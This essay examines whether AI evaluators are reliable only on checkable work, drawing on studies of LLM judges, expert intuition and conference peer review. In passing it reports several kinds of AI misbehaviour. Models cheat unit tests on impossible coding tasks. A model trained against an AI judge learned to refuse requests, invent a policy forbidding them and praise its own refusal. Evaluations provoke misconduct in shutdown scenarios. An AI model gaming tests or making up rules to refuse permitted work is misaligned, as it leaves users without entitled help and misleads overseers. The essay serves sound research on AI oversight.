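# Whether AI evaluators become reliable only where human oversight is least needed

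## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work by another model or a person. Developers use AI judges to grade new models and to supply rewards in training, and researchers have begun to try them on research proposals. Their reliability depends a good deal on what they are judging.

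Suppose a programmer asks a model for a program that sorts customer records, and an AI judge reads the program and passes it. The programmer also has forty unit tests, short scripts that run the program on a given input and compare the output with the right one. If the judge is wrong, a test will probably fail within seconds and the programmer loses very little. Now suppose a foundation asks the same judge to grade a proposal for a five-year research programme, and the judge returns 8 out of 10 with a page of fluent reasons. The foundation has no test to run, and two senior researchers in the field might well disagree about the proposal. The foundation will learn only years later if the programme comes to nothing, and it will never learn what the rejected proposals would have produced.

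The worry is that AI judges will become reliable on work like the program, where tests would catch errors anyway, and stay weak on work like the proposal, where errors go unnoticed and do the most harm. Leading AI companies do not yet seem to let AI make decisions of the second kind. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The assessment found no evidence that any of four such companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

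Put like that, the worry bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

- AI judges are less accurate on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, than on checkable tasks, whose results an automatic check or a measurement can confirm cheaply and soon.
- Nobody can measure well how accurate AI judges are on fuzzy tasks.
- Checkable tasks are the ones where human oversight is least needed.
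- On fuzzy tasks, human oversight works better than AI judgment.

The claim about lower accuracy and the claim about measurement are in tension. If nobody could measure accuracy on fuzzy tasks at all, nobody could know that it was lower. Anyone who holds both claims has to argue either from the theory that judgment should be worse where feedback is poor, or from the minority of fuzzy tasks on which the truth came out later.

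The claim about checkable tasks is not obvious. Tests can be incomplete, and a model can write code that passes them without doing the job, so somebody still has to review the tests. Anthropic found that, by default, its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of what may go wrong in AI-run research.

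The comparison with people matters most in practice. AI judges are poor at grading research programmes, but that is a reason to give the job to a human committee only if the committee does better.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a general-purpose or specially trained language model with instructions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a combination of a model, a prompt template and a rubric, and a change to any of these can change the verdict. The prompt typically gives the model a role, sets out the criteria, supplies the work and specifies the form of the answer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the score. In pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees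 two responses and chooses the better one. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the model's own knowledge may be unreliable.

A rubric breaks the verdict into items, such as whether a report gives a source for each figure, or it describes what each score level means. This makes a vague question easier to handle, but every item still requires some judgment. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in advanced models' judgments of whether research reports and coding work met fine-grained items. Models also tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). Pairwise judging has a similar weakness. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), one of the stronger judges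 tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Developers accept this because expert graders are slow and expensive. Some of the uses are important. Jan Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (2025) describes how Anthropic, where Leike works on alignment, measures whether its models behave as their developers intend. An auditing model puts the model under test into a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to provoke misconduct, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best alignment metric available.

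Developers also use AI judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that received higher rewards. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, an automatic check can supply the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so the reward comes from an AI judge or from a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

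Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges score each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would give a reward of 7.4. They mostly avoided pairwise comparison because it takes more computation. Eight answers need only eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts.

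One of the small models trained against an AI judge learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate. On a popular creative-writing test, AI judges preferred the model's answers to the baseline system's about 90% of the time. A judge that does well on ordinary answers can therefore fail badly once another model has trained against it or a similar judge.

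### Checkable, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. At the fuzzy end, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and competent people may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. "Crisp", "verifiable" and "checkable" mean nearly the same thing in this literature.

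Most real work mixes the two. The sorting program passes or fails its forty tests, but whether those tests cover the cases that matter and whether another programmer could maintain the program are fuzzy questions. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using code to check whatever it can, such as word counts and file formats, and AI judges to assess tone and comprehension. The paper's reason is that AI judges are bad at mechanical checks and often make up evidence to support a verdict that the work complies.

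A fuzzy task is not always hard to supervise. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a picture of a bus, but people recognise one at a glance and agree with each other, so they can correct a model that gets it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues use "hard to supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Reviewers' random errors tend to average out over many reviews, but a bias they all share remains, and a model trained on their approval will learn to satisfy it.

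Checkability and the quality of human judgment are therefore separate dimensions, and tasks turn up in all four corners. The placements below are rough.

| Task | Can a check or measurement settle it? | How good is unaided human judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function that has unit tests | Yes, within seconds | Good, though slower than the tests |
| Keeping a long document under a word limit | Yes, with a word counter | Poor by eye |
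| Saying whether a picture contains a bus | No complete rule exists | Very good |
| Writing a clear short essay | No | Good enough to train a model on |
| Choosing among five-year research programmes | Only years later, and only for those that went ahead | Doubtful |
| Estimating the probability that a new AI system is safe to deploy | Not without risking the harm | Probably flawed in ways reviewers share |

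The worry is about the last two rows, and people disagree about how much research belongs there. Bowkis and colleagues think much of it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. He distinguishes between work judged only by whether a number went up, "normal science", which uses experiments and mathematics, and "conceptual research", which people evaluate essentially by thinking about it. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. His doubts are mainly about conceptual research.

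Research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known, is a difficult case on either view. Leike concedes that nobody may know how to evaluate it reliably, and reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work on them. He doesn't think this has to stop the automation of research, because models could try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones. That would help, but someone or something would still have to judge which findings are interesting in order to filter them.

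### Three ways to test a judge

The most direct test uses items whose correct verdict researchers already know. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) applied this test to solutions to mathematics problems and found that difficult problems were also difficult to judge, so a definite answer does not by itself make judging easy. Dev and colleagues create their items by rewriting a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should flip the verdict, or by changing only its layout or wording, which should not. Rewriting partly extends the method to tasks without definite answers, since an essay with a ruined argument is worse than the original even if nobody can say what grade the original deserved. But it only tests for flaws that somebody thought to plant.

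When a task has no answer key, researchers compare the AI judge with experts. Bavaresco (2025) reports such a comparison for 11 models on 20 sets of human annotations, in which reliability varied with the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges. Such a comparison shows whether the AI judge could stand in for those particular people, but not whether they were right. On a hard-to-supervise task, a judge that made all the same mistakes as the experts would get a perfect score, and one that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. For a related reason, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for documenting AI judges, that matching a reference covers only one aspect of validity and that the assessment should also include the consequences of using the scores.

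Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, AI judges of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. AI judges can agree and still be wrong when their errors are correlated, meaning that they make the same mistakes.

The other option is to wait for results. Kanke had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers, state the probability that each would pass a set threshold, and rank them. A separate model then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. This matters because a funder normally sees results only from what it funded, so it never discovers which rejections were mistakes. The outcomes could show only whether an experiment passed its threshold. Whether it had been worth running was still a matter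 of opinion, for which Kanke relied on three AI auditors.

Results also depend partly on luck. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models' predictions with the actual scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and re-ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much scores varied by chance. For some questions, waiting for results is dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute observes that the quality of a research idea often shows up eventually in something measurable, such as profit or a benchmark score. But nobody can safely deploy a misaligned superintelligent system to find out that the research behind it was bad.

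### Accuracy, kappa and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. It means little without a baseline. In pairwise comparison, guessing gives 50%. If 80 of 100 proposals are sound, a judge that approves everything is 80% accurate but can't tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Kanke cites work that found language models strongly biased towards approval when asked whether research proposals were sound.

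Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect from two raters who hand out their verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Say that experts approve 80 of 100 proposals and an AI judge approves 90. Both approve the same 75 and both reject the same 5, so they agree on 80 and p_o is 0.80. By chance they would both approve 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the proposals and both reject 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which makes p_e 0.74. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The 80% agreement was mostly a shared habit of saying yes. The judge that approves everything also agrees with the experts 80% of the time, and its kappa is exactly zero.

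Whether a kappa is good depends on how well people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues estimated this human ceiling for two datasets. On a broad collection of paired answers, the best AI judge reached 0.753 and the human annotators 0.920, so there was room to improve. On a set of technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620 and the humans 0.562. Once a judge matches the human labels about as well as people match each other, more agreement is very weak evidence that the judge is right.

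The Brier score is better suited to judgments that are forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a judge that gives an experiment a 70% chance of passing its threshold scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the experiment passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A single forecast is little evidence of skill, so researchers average the scores over many forecasts and compare the result with the average for a forecaster who knows only the base rate. If 40% of experiments pass, a forecaster who always answers "40%" averages 0.24, and a judge has to score below that to show that it can tell promising experiments from the rest.

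## The argument from feedback, and the record of human experts

One reason to expect AI judges to do worse on fuzzy tasks is how they learn. To improve the judge that passed the sorting program, a developer can collect 10,000 programs, have the judge pass or fail each one, run the unit tests, and reward the judge whenever its verdict matches the result. The tests also show where the judge goes wrong. It might, for example, pass almost every program that crashes on an empty file. The developer can then train it on more programs like that and run the tests again to see whether the fault is gone.

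The foundation can do very little of this. Its archive might hold 200 research programmes with known results, but nothing on what the rejected proposals would have produced. It does have plenty of reviewers' grades. An AI evaluator trained on those grades learns what reviewers approve of, including any bias they have towards famous laboratories, and testing it against more of their grades won't reveal that bias.

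In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes the rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task trainable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results track quality closely, and the checks can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, similarly says that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get a reward for them.

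Wei's rule is about doing tasks, and judging is itself a task. The sorting example shows how a developer can train a model to judge. Research proposals score poorly on nearly all of Wei's properties. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

AI judges could still be good at some fuzzy tasks under this argument. People judge short essays, for example, well enough for their approval to be a useful reward. The argument predicts trouble on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's approval is a poor guide to quality. It also assumes that skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks, which needs to be tested in training experiments. Some tasks can also be made easier to supervise. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance makes a laborious check trivial.

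### Which errors get through review

Suppose a model writes 1,000 research reports. A hundred of them contain a visible error, such as a total that doesn't add up. Another hundred contain a hidden error, such as comparing two groups without mentioning that they differed from the start. A reviewer catches nine in ten of the visible errors and one in ten of the hidden ones, and the model corrects whatever the reviewer catches.

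| | Before review | Caught | Left after one review | Left after a second, similar review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a visible error | 100 (10%) | 90 | 10 (1%) | 1 |
| Reports with a hidden error | 100 (10%) | 10 | 90 (9%) | 81 |

The review was worth doing, since it halved the number of faulty reports. But hidden errors, which were half of all errors before the review, are 90% of those that remain. Of the hundred errors the reviewer caught, 90 were visible, so anyone who judged the model by the reviewer's records would wrongly conclude that it mostly makes careless slips. A second reviewer with the same blind spots removes nearly all the remaining visible errors but leaves 81 of the 90 hidden ones.

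Training on approval repeats this selection many times. Bowkis and colleagues call the effect optimisation pressure, and expect it to leave mostly the errors in AI-generated research that reviewers are least likely to catch. How bad this gets depends on how reviewers treat sound work, which the table leaves out.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training makes each kind of report more or less common in proportion to its approval rate. If the reviewer approves all the sound reports, ten rounds eliminate the visible errors and slowly reduce the hidden ones, from 10% of reports to about 4%.

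Now suppose the reviewer approves only 80% of sound reports, because some are full of caveats or have disappointing results, but still approves 90% of reports with hidden errors. After ten rounds, the share of reports with hidden errors has risen from 10% to about 29%. The share of sound reports has fallen from 80% to 71%, but the overall approval rate has risen from 74% to 83%, so anyone judging by the approval rate would think the training was going well.

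Real training is much messier than this, but the central question is still whether the reviewer ever rates flawed work above sound work. An AI judge did so in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a model learned to refuse requests and invent a policy to justify the refusal.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The argument so far assumes that people often can't see what is wrong with a piece of work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given while at OpenAI, Leike (2023) was more hopeful, on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones they could never build. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large body of code, but can confirm it quickly once somebody points to the line and supplies an input that makes the program fail. Leike claimed that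 the principle also holds for academic research, including alignment research.

The bug example contains a practical proposal to have one model look for flaws in another's work and leave people to confirm them. Leike described an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by a person, or by a person who had planted a subtle flaw. They found more flaws in all three kinds of summary when they also had critiques written by a model, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle at that stage.

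Leike conceded some exceptions, such as that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Asked about harder problems, he doubted that anyone has a good way to work out which economic policies are good. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

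Even where evaluating work is easier than doing it, the evaluation may not be reliable. Judging a five-year research programme is easier than carrying it out, but the people who judge it may still be wrong half the time.

Confirming a flaw is also easier than ruling flaws out. A critic can prove that a program has a bug by supplying an input that crashes it, but a critic who finds nothing hasn't shown that the program has no bugs. To rule flaws out, a reviewer has to think of everything that could be wrong, and missing one flaw can be enough to let bad work through. Smartphone shoppers are good at comparing screens, but they can't tell in the shop whether the battery will fail in two years. The shop example works as well as it does because most of what shoppers care about is visible, and reviews and returns eventually expose the rest.

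Some flaws remain in dispute even after a critic has pointed them out. For example, two competent researchers can both understand the objection that an experiment on a small model shows nothing about large ones, and still disagree about whether it is right. In the talk, Leike hoped to obtain alignment research free of any flaw that people could confirm once it was shown to them. That would rule out mistakes in code, statistics and proofs, which are a lot of what goes wrong in research, but not a mistaken view of which experiments matter.

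Leike also acknowledged that it is hard to know when to trust an AI assistant on work that people can't evaluate directly. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, recorded later that year, he said that RLHF would not scale to aligning superintelligence, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Yet when Filan asked how a model would learn to choose the next research project, Leike suggested that a person could reward it for directions that look good, without waiting for the project to finish. That may be the only practical option, but it has the problem shown in the selection example, since the person has to approve or reject the direction before anyone knows where it leads.

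So Leike's principle is strongest for puzzles, proofs and well-tested code, and still good for any work whose flaws are obvious once pointed out. The feedback argument is stronger where flaws take years to show or where experts can't agree that they are flaws. A research proposal usually raises both kinds of question, so a judge could be excellent at checking its statistics and nearly useless at deciding whether the project is worth five years of work.

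### Experts with and without feedback

The feedback argument applies to people as well as machines. If it is correct, people should judge well where they quickly find out whether they were right, and poorly elsewhere. Psychologists have studied this for decades.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), came to the study of expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who often picked a good course of action without comparing it with any other. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, working in the same tradition, had studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who noticed life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he could tell how each candidate would turn out, and he still felt this after statistics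 from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to be predictable, and enough practice and feedback to learn its regularities. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, and a commander who sees many fires can learn to recognize them. There are almost no public signs of a share's future price, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price.

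Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed sharply about experts because they studied experts at different kinds of task. Decision researchers had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them flawed, while cognitive scientists had looked at experts on static subjects, such as physicists, and found them impressive. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and the suitability of the task, so even a very able person will not become a good judge if the task is unsuitable.

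Shanteau's review of professions, as summarised by Kahneman and Klein, found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that separated the two groups. In these respects, most people who evaluate research proposals are closer to admissions officers than to livestock judges.

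Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be expert at assessing the money customers owe a company but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal among professionals, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the expertise stops. The same would be true of an AI judge that earned its reputation on code and then started grading research plans.

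Weather forecasting shows how much the task matters within a single profession. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reported on a study of temperature and precipitation forecasts in which forecasters were highly accurate and agreed with each other. The tasks differed much more than the forecasters did, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy.

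Political forecasting is the best-known example of poor expert judgment. Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events for about fifteen years. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. They blame the task rather than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

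If they are right, that matters for AI judges as well. A judge can fail because nobody has told it which of its past verdicts were wrong, which better records might fix, or because the outcome is unpredictable, which neither better records nor a more capable model will fix. Both problems probably affect judgments of research programmes, and they are hard to separate because, as Larrick and Feiler observe in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

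Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions regularly came true because he was spreading the disease. Funders face a milder version of this risk. A proposal that wins a large grant gets staff, equipment and attention, so it will often look like a good choice later even if a rejected proposal would have done as well with the same money.

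This evidence has limits. Shanteau's professions differ in many ways besides feedback, and nobody assigned people to them at random. Kahneman and Klein also write mainly about intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind automatically, whereas a review panel reads, argues and writes reasons. But court judges and admissions officers deliberate too, and Shanteau lists them among the poor performers.

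Simple formulas often make more accurate judgments than human experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

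Kahneman and Klein say that building such formulas takes a body of similar cases and a reliable, measurable outcome. A foundation has neither for five-year research programmes, so the formulas' success does not by itself support AI judges. An older experiment in their article suggests that some of the gain is possible without outcomes. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's own diagnoses. On new cases the formula almost always beat the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's habits without the day-to-day variation. An AI judge trained on reviewers' grades might beat the reviewers in the same way, though it would still have the biases they share. It would also have to be consistent, and a judge is inconsistent if it changes its verdict when two answers swap places.

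### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers' verdicts on research are the human judgments most like the ones this worry is about. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much those verdicts depend on who does the reviewing.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first test, which they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 conference. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, and both reviewed the same random tenth of the submissions without seeing each other's decisions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. The committees accepted 43 and 44 papers respectively, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted. These figures give a kappa of about 0.33.

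The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the test with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other did not accept it 50.6% of the time.

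Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many papers are borderline. It drops to 16.0% if a near miss from one committee and a marginal acceptance from the other count as agreement. But the committees agreed less as the choice became more selective. One picked 29 papers for the conference's two highest honours and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A foundation that funds one proposal in thirty is in a similar position. On 24 papers, one committee was unanimously in favour and the other unanimously against, so an author could have received a unanimous verdict from either and had no reason to doubt it.

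Authors did not agree much better about their own papers. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about their relative merits roughly a third of the time. They knew the work as well as anybody could, so hurried reading probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

More recent evidence is less direct. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided in each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend over time. These estimates are probably too low, because the method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that got a decision.

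Disagreement shows that at least one committee was wrong, or that there was no right answer. It doesn't show how often they were both wrong. Cortes and Lawrence make the point with two imaginary committees that accept papers according to the number of references. They would agree perfectly and be useless. Their own statistical model of the 2014 scores has a similar catch. It divides each score into three parts:

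score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The estimated variances were 1.28 for "quality", 0.24 for differences in reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for the remainder. With leniency removed, quality accounts for about half of the variation, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27). But "quality" in this model is whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so it would include any prejudice they all share.

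Cortes and Lawrence looked at how often the papers were cited over the next seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and later citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers could to some extent tell weak papers from the rest, but their scores did not predict which accepted papers would be cited most.

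Citations are a rough measure of influence and a worse one of truth. Accepted papers also have similar scores, which pushes any correlation towards zero, and reviewers were told to judge quality separately from likely impact. When they were asked about impact, the correlation for accepted papers rose to 0.16. That is still very weak, even though these reviewers had finished papers with results, while the foundation's reviewers have only a plan.

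### Would people do better?

The feedback argument also applies to human experts, who judge well where they can learn from their mistakes and badly where they can't. When they assess research, their verdicts depend heavily on which experts happen to get the paper. We therefore can't assume that human oversight works better than AI judgment on fuzzy tasks. This record doesn't show that AI judges are any better either, so a foundation would have to test both on the same proposals.

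Science has made a lot of progress with judges like these. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly supposed light must travel through. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to change their minds. Physics advanced despite this poor judgment because later experiments corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, and that alignment can't rely on it because some of the decisive tests would not be safe to run.

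Whether people and models make the same mistakes may matter more than their average accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers will make errors, it may be better for them to make different ones, because then no type of paper is always rejected. An author whom one committee turns down can try another conference next year. If a single AI judge screened every submission at every conference, an unusual kind of good paper might never be accepted.

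A second reviewer is also more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table above, a second person with the same blind spots as the first left 81 hidden errors. A second judge with unrelated blind spots would leave 45, even though it caught only half of the hidden errors. An AI judge might fill that role, since a model can read every line of code and every cited paper without getting tired. But if its developers trained it on the approval of the same kind of reviewer, it will probably miss much of what those reviewers miss.

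Unfamiliar errors can also be harder for reviewers to catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make "alien mistakes", which people overlook because no human colleague would make them. In their example, an AI agent designs a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model under test can read it. A reviewer experienced in catching human errors would have had no practice with this kind. People may also check an AI judge less carefully than they would check a colleague. Kahneman and Klein want humans to supervise any formula that replaces human judgment, but they also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

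## AI judges and automatic checks where the right answer is known

Three large studies in 2026 tested AI judges on items with known verdicts, ranging from mathematics problems to long research reports. AI judges clearly do worse on longer work. It is harder to say whether they also do worse on fuzzier work, partly because people disagree about the right verdict.

### Planted faults in research records

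Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the records of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources, read them and write a report. An AI editor put one fault into each record and changed nothing else. The altered record might show the agent searching for the wrong year, citing a source that doesn't support its claim, or stating a conclusion without the evidence for it. Two annotators with graduate-level training confirmed that the altered version had the fault and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered records, and a judge got a pair right if it gave the original the higher score.

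| Where the fault was | Pairs | Best of 14 judges | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | 45.7% | 37.1% | 19.3% |
| The agent's use of tools | 132 | 54.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| The final report | 200 | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% |

The judge scored the two versions separately, and a tie counted as a miss, so the 50% expected from a coin toss is the wrong baseline for these results. One model, Qwen3-32B, got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right. Random scoring would have got some right, so the model presumably gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

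Some ties are understandable because some of the faults were tiny. In one report, the editor only changed "admits" to "admit", and a judge that rates a long report 4 out of 5 has no reason to drop to 3 over a missing letter. In another, the editor changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. That edit also changed only one letter, but it made the claim false, and a reader relying on the report would want the judge to notice.

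The judges caught some kinds of fault much more often than others. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of those in which the agent made a claim that its sources didn't support. Wang and colleagues single out checking evidence as a weakness. Their figures support this for reasoning and tool use, but less so for final reports, where the best judge caught 52% of the faults involving evidence or invented facts, and no judge caught more than 43% of those in which the report went off topic or left part of the question unanswered.

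Much of the difficulty came from the length of the records. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only the altered step, with the earlier steps as context, its accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. All four judges tested this way improved on both records and reports. A few faults became harder to detect, such as a gradual drift off topic, which shows up only in the whole text. Scoring every step also costs more.

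Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several attempts. When the judges had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven faulty versions, their accuracy fell even lower, especially on full records.

The scoring scale matters too. In small tests by Dev and colleagues, judges were fairly steady in yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content and much less steady in scoring school essays from 1 to 6. Essay quality is less clear-cut than harmfulness, but a six-point scale also leaves more room for error. On average, all four judges came within half a point of the intended essay score.

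### Longer or fuzzier?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* gives a much better picture of AI judges. In its test, RuVerBench, the judge sees a piece of work and one rubric item, and must decide whether the work meets that item. The test has 1,615 such questions about research reports and 843 about the records of coding agents, and human annotators settled the right answer to each. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the judge says yes when the item is met and how often it says no when it isn't. Guessing or always saying yes gives 50%.

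On research reports, the best of 18 judges scored 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final agreed labels. On coding records, the best judge scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. By this measure, the best judges are about as reliable as trained people.

The results differ from REFLECT's mostly because the judges are asked a different question. A RuVerBench judge is told what to look for, while a REFLECT judge has to notice a flaw without a hint and then give it enough weight to lower the score. Confirming a flaw is easier than ruling flaws out, and this also seems true of AI judges.

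An AI judge can make mistakes even when it is told what to check. In one RuVerBench example, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule. It refuses, but explains that a rule forbids it. The rubric item is whether the assistant kept its hidden instructions to itself. The judge wrongly answers yes because the assistant refused to reveal the secret, which was good behaviour but not what the item covers.

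Seventeen of the 18 judges did worse on coding than on research reports, and so did the people, even though coding is easier to check. This suggests that fuzziness was not the main problem. The coding records were probably harder to judge because they were longer. They averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), full of failed attempts and repairs, while the research reports averaged about 7,000. Every model tested also lost accuracy, often by more than ten points, when a single request about a coding record covered four or five rubric items.

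Some evidence suggests that fuzziness also matters. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on items about format and 86.4% on items about logic. Most other judges showed a similar gap, although the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed none.

But RuVerBench could not have shown much of an effect, because it left out the fuzziest items. It dropped about 6% of the original rubric items, including those that called for a subjective preference and those that nobody could settle from the evidence supplied. The results on the remaining items show that AI judges can apply a clear criterion to a fuzzy piece of work. If the foundation asked an AI judge whether a proposal includes a control group, it could probably trust the answer. RuVerBench would have left out a question like whether the project deserves five years of funding.

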